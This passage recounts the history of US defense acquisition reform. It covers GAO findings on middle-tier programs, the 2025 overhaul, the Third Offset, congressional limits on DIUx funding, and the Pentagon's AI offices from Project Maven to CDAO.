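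The main problem is immature technology. The Pentagon rates readiness on a scale from 1 to 9, and GAO generally counts a technology as mature at level 7, or level 6 for satellites. Of 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Eleven programs began without identifying which technologies they depended on. The Army did not identify the critical technologies for its XM30 infantry vehicle until seven years after the program joined the middle tier, and several turned out to be immature.

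GAO found growing evidence that middle-tier programs were not delivering usable equipment faster. At least two missile programs had delayed leaving the pathway by a year or more. The F-15EX fighter did better, entering rapid fielding with mature technology and reaching full-rate production within five years. GAO looked only at expensive programs, though, and smaller ones may have done better.

### Does speed just postpone the risk?

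These results support an old objection to fast purchasing. A program that skips early reviews still has to solve the same engineering problems, but may discover them later, when it has spent more money and has less time to change its plans. Moving fast can also weaken security. Only four of 19 middle-tier programs told GAO that they had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another pathway.

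Defenders of fast programs can reply that long reviews have not prevented late failures either. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling a new control system for GPS satellites in late 2025, after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. The Navy cut a frigate program from 20 ships to two after years of unstable design. A five-year limit should at least force a decision sooner. GAO recommended that fast programs start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, which is close to the rule Congress had written for major programs in section 806. GAO did not recommend restoring the old reviews.

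The reply is persuasive about reviews but less so about the amount of money at risk. Thornberry was willing to see prototypes fail when they cost $10 million, or perhaps $50 million, but the 23 middle-tier programs cost an average of about $2 billion each. A failed prototype at that price looks much more like the failed weapons programs he was trying to avoid.

### The 2025 and 2026 overhaul

In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense (now called the secretary of war by the administration), announced a broad overhaul of military purchasing. It renamed the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System, according to *From DAS to WAS* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Covington. The plan for the overhaul, the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, keeps the middle tier but loosens supervision. Lower-ranking officials will approve programs, and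 a shared data system will replace the boards that advised on them, except when a program seems to be in trouble.

The strategy also eliminates JCIDS, the process that middle-tier programs were already allowed to skip. It calls for modular open designs in all programs wherever practicable, and it replaces lengthy studies of alternatives with experiments and demonstrations. The Pentagon is also considering another pathway, which would use commercial products to connect sensors, command systems and weapons within 24 months. According to the strategy, the middle tier handles single systems well enough but was not designed to join many together.

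The strategy is less clear about immature technology. It calls for more rigorous assessments, but suggests that assessments of middle-tier prototypes could focus only on whether the parts work together. The Pentagon has since agreed with GAO's recommendation on mature technology, but GAO still lists it as open. Staffing may also be a problem, because the plan gives program offices more decisions to make while many are losing people. Of 48 programs GAO asked, 37 reported staff cuts.

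Congress added its own reforms in the FY2026 NDAA, enacted in December 2025. It told the Pentagon to deliver equipment quickly, consult its users and test ideas through experiments. It also supported managing related programs together and buying more commercial products. In July 2026, GAO still treated the middle tier and the open-design requirement as in force.

### How much of this is AI?

In the FY2017 NDAA, Congress tried to direct some rapid prototyping toward AI. It authorized $250 million for small and nontraditional companies from the Rapid Prototyping Fund, which section 804 had created. The list of desired projects, reprinted in MITRE's *Middle Tier Acquisition NDAA Language*, included drone swarms and small radar satellites with "on-board machine learning". Authorization did not guarantee that appropriators would provide the money. The program's authority expired in September 2026.

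In 2020 the Pentagon created a separate acquisition pathway for software. Programs on it use shorter requirements documents, make formal agreements with users and release frequent updates. This suits AI better than a five-year prototyping project, because developers may want to replace a model several times in that time. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred pathway for all software development, including software in weapons.

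Few expensive weapons programs have moved to the software pathway. GAO found three using it in 2026, up from none a year earlier, while 48 others used modern software methods on other pathways. Two of the three had switched after their five years in the middle tier ran out, and the third, the XM30, was using both pathways. GAO does not count AI separately, but these figures suggest that AI built into a major weapon will usually go through the same pathway as the weapon. GAO's review covers costly weapons, so it would leave out most stand-alone AI tools.

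## The Third Offset, the Silicon Valley office and the first AI provisions

The laws described so far changed how the Pentagon could buy technology. Its leaders also had a plan for what to buy, called the Third Offset Strategy. AI was far more important in that plan than in Thornberry's bills.

### What the Third Offset was

An offset strategy uses technology to make up for an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter a larger Soviet army. In the 1970s it turned to guided weapons, better sensors and stealth aircraft. By 2014 Russia and China were learning to counter those technologies, and that November the Pentagon announced that it would look for a third offset.

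Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense and the strategy's main architect, expected the advantage to come from AI and autonomy. Learning software would find patterns in more data than analysts could read, and other software would help commanders make decisions. Crewed aircraft would fly with uncrewed ones, and networked weapons would keep working under electronic attack.

The Third Offset strategy was hard to define, which made it hard for Congress to fund. *Tensions Arise between DOD and Congress over Future of Defense Innovation* (Thomas, 2016) reports that Stephen Welby, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators the strategy was not a document anyone could find in a drawer. The Senate Armed Services Committee had authorized $400 million for offset technologies the year before, and the final spending bill provided $100 million. By May 2016 the committee judged that the Pentagon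 had spent only $6 million of this on "true offset technologies", and it discontinued the funding.

Thornberry was more welcoming and endorsed the strategy in April 2016, in the summary of his draft FY2017 NDAA, the House Armed Services Committee's *Highlights of the Chairman's Mark H.R. 4909*. He thought it would help the Pentagon focus on deterring and countering Russia and China, but he attached two conditions. The first was more thought about deterrence, including how conventional and nuclear deterrence fit together. This was a sensible request for a strategy mostly about technology, because a new conventional weapon can make a crisis more dangerous if it threatens an opponent's nuclear forces. The second was that the Pentagon, while pursuing innovation, should remove the barriers that kept private firms and their inventions out of the military.

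The final FY2017 NDAA also adopted the Senate's plan to split the top acquisition post in two, with one under secretary to take risks on new technology and another to deliver equipment on time and within budget. *Congress Passes National Defense Authorization Act* (Thomas, 2016) reports that the Obama administration had objected that research and purchasing belonged together.

### How the House restricted DIUx

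Ash Carter, who became defense secretary in 2015, opened DIUx in Silicon Valley that year to find commercial technology for the military. In April 2016 one of Thornberry's subcommittees proposed restricting the office's funding, even though it seemed like the kind of effort he would support.

The House Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities' *H.R. 4909—FY17 National Defense Authorization Bill* called DIUx "a helpful step" toward companies that did not usually work in defense. But the subcommittee worried that DIUx concentrated on one region, was getting a lot of money for such a new organization, and had too little guidance and too little coordination with military laboratories. It also thought the Pentagon was trying to attract companies without fixing the slow contracting that had driven them away, a concern close to Thornberry's second condition.

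Under the subcommittee's text, DIUx could spend no more than 80 percent of its money until the secretary sent Congress a report containing the office's charter, its measures of success and its plans for new sites. The report also had to explain how DIUx would avoid duplicating the work of DARPA and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for the intelligence agencies.

The funding tables in the House committee's bill were much harsher. They removed all $30 million the Pentagon had requested for DIUx's research and development, and the White House cited this among its reasons for threatening a veto, according to FedScoop's *Obama threatens veto of defense bill over tech outpost funding* (2016). The bill did not separately list the $14.7 million the Pentagon had also requested to run the office.

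Carter had already begun to change the office. In a speech that May, which the Belfer Center published as *What's Next for DoD's First Start-Up*, he said DIUx had met more than 500 entrepreneurs and firms and lined up funding for nearly two dozen projects, but he also acknowledged shortcomings. He brought in new leaders who reported directly to him and announced a second office in Boston. A third opened in Austin in September.

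The Senate bill had no similar limit on DIUx's spending, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bill would withhold cash from Carter's innovation hubs* (2016). The two chambers still agreed on a version that restricted research money more strictly than the House subcommittee had.

| Stage in 2016 | Research money ($30 million requested) | Operating money ($14.7 million requested) |
|---|---|---|
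| House subcommittee, April | 80 percent available before the report | 80 percent available before the report |
| House committee's bill, May | Request removed, with the 80 percent limit on any money provided | 80 percent available before the report |
| Senate bill | No similar limit | No similar limit |
| Final law, December | Request removed, with 25 percent of any money provided available before the report | 75 percent available before the report |

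News reports gave several different percentages for the final law. The figures in the table come from section 222 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017* (2016).

The appropriators could still give DIUx money after the request was removed, and the spending limit would then apply. If they had provided the full request, DIUx could have spent $7.5 million on research and about $11 million on operations before the report arrived.

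The House and Senate negotiators were "cautiously optimistic" about Carter's changes but thought DIUx had not concentrated on delivering "game-changing technologies" quickly. Defense Daily's *Congress checks rapid expansion of DIUx tech outreach* reports that they also objected to its narrow customer base. Most of its work was for Special Operations Command, which already had special purchasing powers. They feared that if the Pentagon recruited new companies without removing the usual obstacles, those companies would become frustrated and refuse defense work.

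The restriction began in the House, and Senate staff were divided over the office. Bill Greenwalt of the Senate Armed Services Committee said the committee thought DIUx should keep receiving money, if only as a laboratory for new ways of working with companies. His colleague Anish Goel complained that Carter flew over the Pentagon's own laboratories on the way to San Francisco, according to FedScoop's *Three-quarters of DIUx funding under fire in authorization bill*.

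### Thornberry's questions in 2017

In August 2017, when DIUx was about two years old, Thornberry called it "a good and important initiative" but said he did not want it to become a gigantic bureaucracy (*Experimental defence unit funds new tech but faces skeptics*, an Associated Press story on iNFOnews). He asked what it did that other offices did not. He said that spending money quickly was not enough and that he wanted to know how much the work improved the military's capability.

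With a staff of about 45, DIUx had awarded $100 million to 45 pilot projects and was making awards within four months. Most of the contracts had gone to start-ups and smaller firms. Private investors had put about $2 billion into the companies, so the military was benefiting from research it had not paid for. AI was one of the office's five fields, and one of its companies, Shield AI, was developing a small drone that could fly indoors without a pilot.

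The office also had a reasonable answer to concerns that it overlapped with DARPA and In-Q-Tel. Its managing director, Raj Shah, had said in 2016 that DIUx worked only with commercial technology that had already attracted substantial outside investment. DARPA pays for research that may have no commercial market, and In-Q-Tel mainly serves intelligence agencies. The three might talk to the same company, but for different purposes.

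Thornberry's question about results was harder to answer. The number of awards and the time they took showed that DIUx could sign agreements, but not whether the products helped anyone. Three projects accounted for nearly a third of the spending, and one of them was an undisclosed simulation program. The clearest success was $2.7 million worth of software from Pivotal that the Air Force was already using to plan aerial refueling.

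Some of the office's supporters oversold it. Representative Steve Russell, an Oklahoma Republican, argued on the House floor for restoring $14 million to DIUx. He said the office had already saved the Air Force that much in fuel in a couple of days, according to Vote Smart's record of the speech. That would be about $7 million a day, and a floor speech is not enough evidence for it. He also credited DIUx with the Predator drone, which first flew two decades before the office existed.

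Thornberry was right to ask about capability, but two years was a short time to show it. DIUx was running the kind of small experiments he had wanted Congress to fund, but his committee had tried to remove its research budget after less than a year. The demand for a report was easier to defend, and Congress could have made it without cutting the money DIUx needed to produce results.

Appropriators gave DIUx $10 million for fiscal year 2017, down from $20 million the year before. DIUx asked for about $30 million for 2018. The Senate's plan included the full amount, while the House version cut it in half.

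### What became of the office

Despite criticism of DIUx, the Pentagon made it permanent in 2018 and dropped "Experimental" from its name, making it the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). Congress later wrote it into title 10 of the U.S. Code through the FY2024 NDAA, according to notes reproduced by CustomsMobile.

The House also changed its position on DIU's funding. In 2022 the administration requested $42.9 million for DIU, and the House Armed Services Committee raised this to $81 million, according to Nextgov's *Spotlight on innovation in the 2023 defense policy bill* (2022). Albon reported in *Lawmakers propose DIU-managed military testing and evaluation cell* that in March 2024 Congress appropriated nearly $1 billion for DIU for fiscal 2024, some $800 million more than in fiscal 2023. Some of the increase was for projects at other Pentagon innovation offices and for helping commercial companies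 with obstacles. The budget reconciliation law of July 2025 added $2 billion, available over several years, for DIU to expand its work on commercial technology.

Worries about overlap continued. While House appropriators were planning the large increase for 2024, Senate appropriators raised concerns about the number of defense innovation programs, according to the American Institute of Physics. Other lawmakers wanted DIU to do more, and the House version of the FY2026 NDAA would have required it to open an office in Israel, according to DefenseScoop's *House lawmakers propose the stand-up of a Defense Innovation Unit office* (2025).

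The growth shows that Congress came to value the office, but a larger budget does not answer Thornberry's question about capability.

### What the Pentagon had begun on AI

The Pentagon started its best-known AI project without waiting for Congress. In April 2017 Work signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, usually called Project Maven. Military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the team was to train software to find and label objects such as vehicles and people, starting with video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Analysts would then check the results. The team had its first algorithms in use overseas by the end of the year.

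Maven also tested the idea that commercial companies would help if the Pentagon made buying from them easier. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's work on the project, and Google then decided not to renew its contract. Thornberry was worried about paperwork, but the employees objected to the work itself, and no change to purchasing law would have satisfied them.

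In April 2018 Jim Mattis, the defense secretary, told Thornberry's committee that he was considering a joint office to bring the military's AI efforts together. In June his deputy, Patrick Shanahan, ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), under the Pentagon's chief information officer. Its first director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven and was not related to Patrick Shanahan. The center was to help the services adopt AI and provide them with shared data and tools.

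### What Congress added in the FY2019 NDAA

Thornberry's committee was drafting its own AI provisions that spring. Its bill would have required the defense secretary to review advances in AI and their potential military uses, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon development of AI, quantum tech urged in defense bill*. It would also have directed Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a council to oversee AI policy and integrate the Pentagon's AI work. The review provision came from the Emerging Threats and Capabilities subcommittee, which Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, then chaired.

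The final law, signed in August 2018, contained two main AI provisions. Section 238 required the Pentagon to coordinate its work on AI and move the technology into operational use. The secretary had a year to choose a senior official who would lead this work and write a strategic plan. The section also required a study of AI and defined the term. Other federal agencies later borrowed the definition, which covered, among other things, systems that learn from data or perform tasks in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight.

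Much of section 238 resembled a section of the FY2017 NDAA that had required a senior official and a strategic plan for directed energy weapons. It did not name the AI council the House had proposed, but it required the new official to regularly convene people from across the Pentagon for much the same purpose, so at least part of the section can be credited to the House.

Section 1051, whose House origins are clearer, created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Stefanik had introduced a bill for such a commission in March 2018. The House draft of the NDAA assigned the review to the secretary instead, but the final law assigned it to an independent commission, in nearly the same words and with the same 180-day deadline for a first report.

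The commission had 15 members. The defense secretary chose two, the commerce secretary chose one, and the senior Republican and Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose one each. Thornberry chose Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. At a hearing of Thornberry's committee that April on the Pentagon's culture of innovation, Schmidt had argued that the Pentagon was better at producing new ideas than at adopting them, which was close to Thornberry's own complaint. Schmidt became chairman, with Work as his deputy.

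Senior executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle served on the commission, and their companies stood to gain if the government bought more AI and cloud computing. They also knew the technology well, and it would have been difficult to find enough experts with no ties to the industry. But their conflict of interest made openness more important, and the commission held its early meetings in private. After the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued, a federal court ruled in 2020 that the commission had to open its meetings to the public.

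In its final report in March 2021, the commission urged the Pentagon to be ready to use AI widely by 2025 and recommended much more federal spending on AI research.

Thornberry played a limited part. He chaired the committee that drafted the House provisions and picked the commission member who later became its chairman, but Stefanik did more of the work on AI. In the statement FedScoop quoted when he released the bill, Thornberry talked about readiness, faster decisions and getting tools to troops, and did not mention AI. In 2016 he had also declined to single out any one technology.

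### From the JAIC to its successor

Because the Pentagon and Congress were working on AI at the same time, it is easy to credit one with the other's decisions.

| Date | Step | Who began it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Project Maven | Pentagon |
| June 2018 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Pentagon |
| August 2018 | Senior AI official, strategic plan and study (section 238) | Congress |
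| August 2018 | National Security Commission on AI (section 1051) | Congress |
| December 2021 | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Pentagon |

The JAIC was already about six weeks old when section 238 took effect, but the law required a study that gave Congress a way to check on it. The RAND Corporation carried out the study and found in 2019 that the JAIC lacked the authority and resources to do its job. It could advise the services about AI but had little power over their budgets or programs.

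Congress responded in the FY2021 NDAA, which was named after Thornberry. The act put the JAIC under the deputy secretary of defense and gave it limited authority to make its own purchases. The Pentagon reorganized again less than a year later, when a memo of December 8, 2021, cited in a law reprinted in DAU's *Software Acquisition*, created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. In 2022 that officer's organization, CDAO, absorbed the JAIC and the Pentagon's data office and digital service. CDAO signed the 2025 agreements with AI companies.

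At about the same time, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and drone images, took over most of Maven's work. In 2023 the agency made Maven a regular program, known as a program of record. By then Maven had spent six years as the kind of separate experiment that Thornberry wanted, although he had not designed it.

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. Seven years earlier, the House had wanted whoever held that post to lead its AI council.
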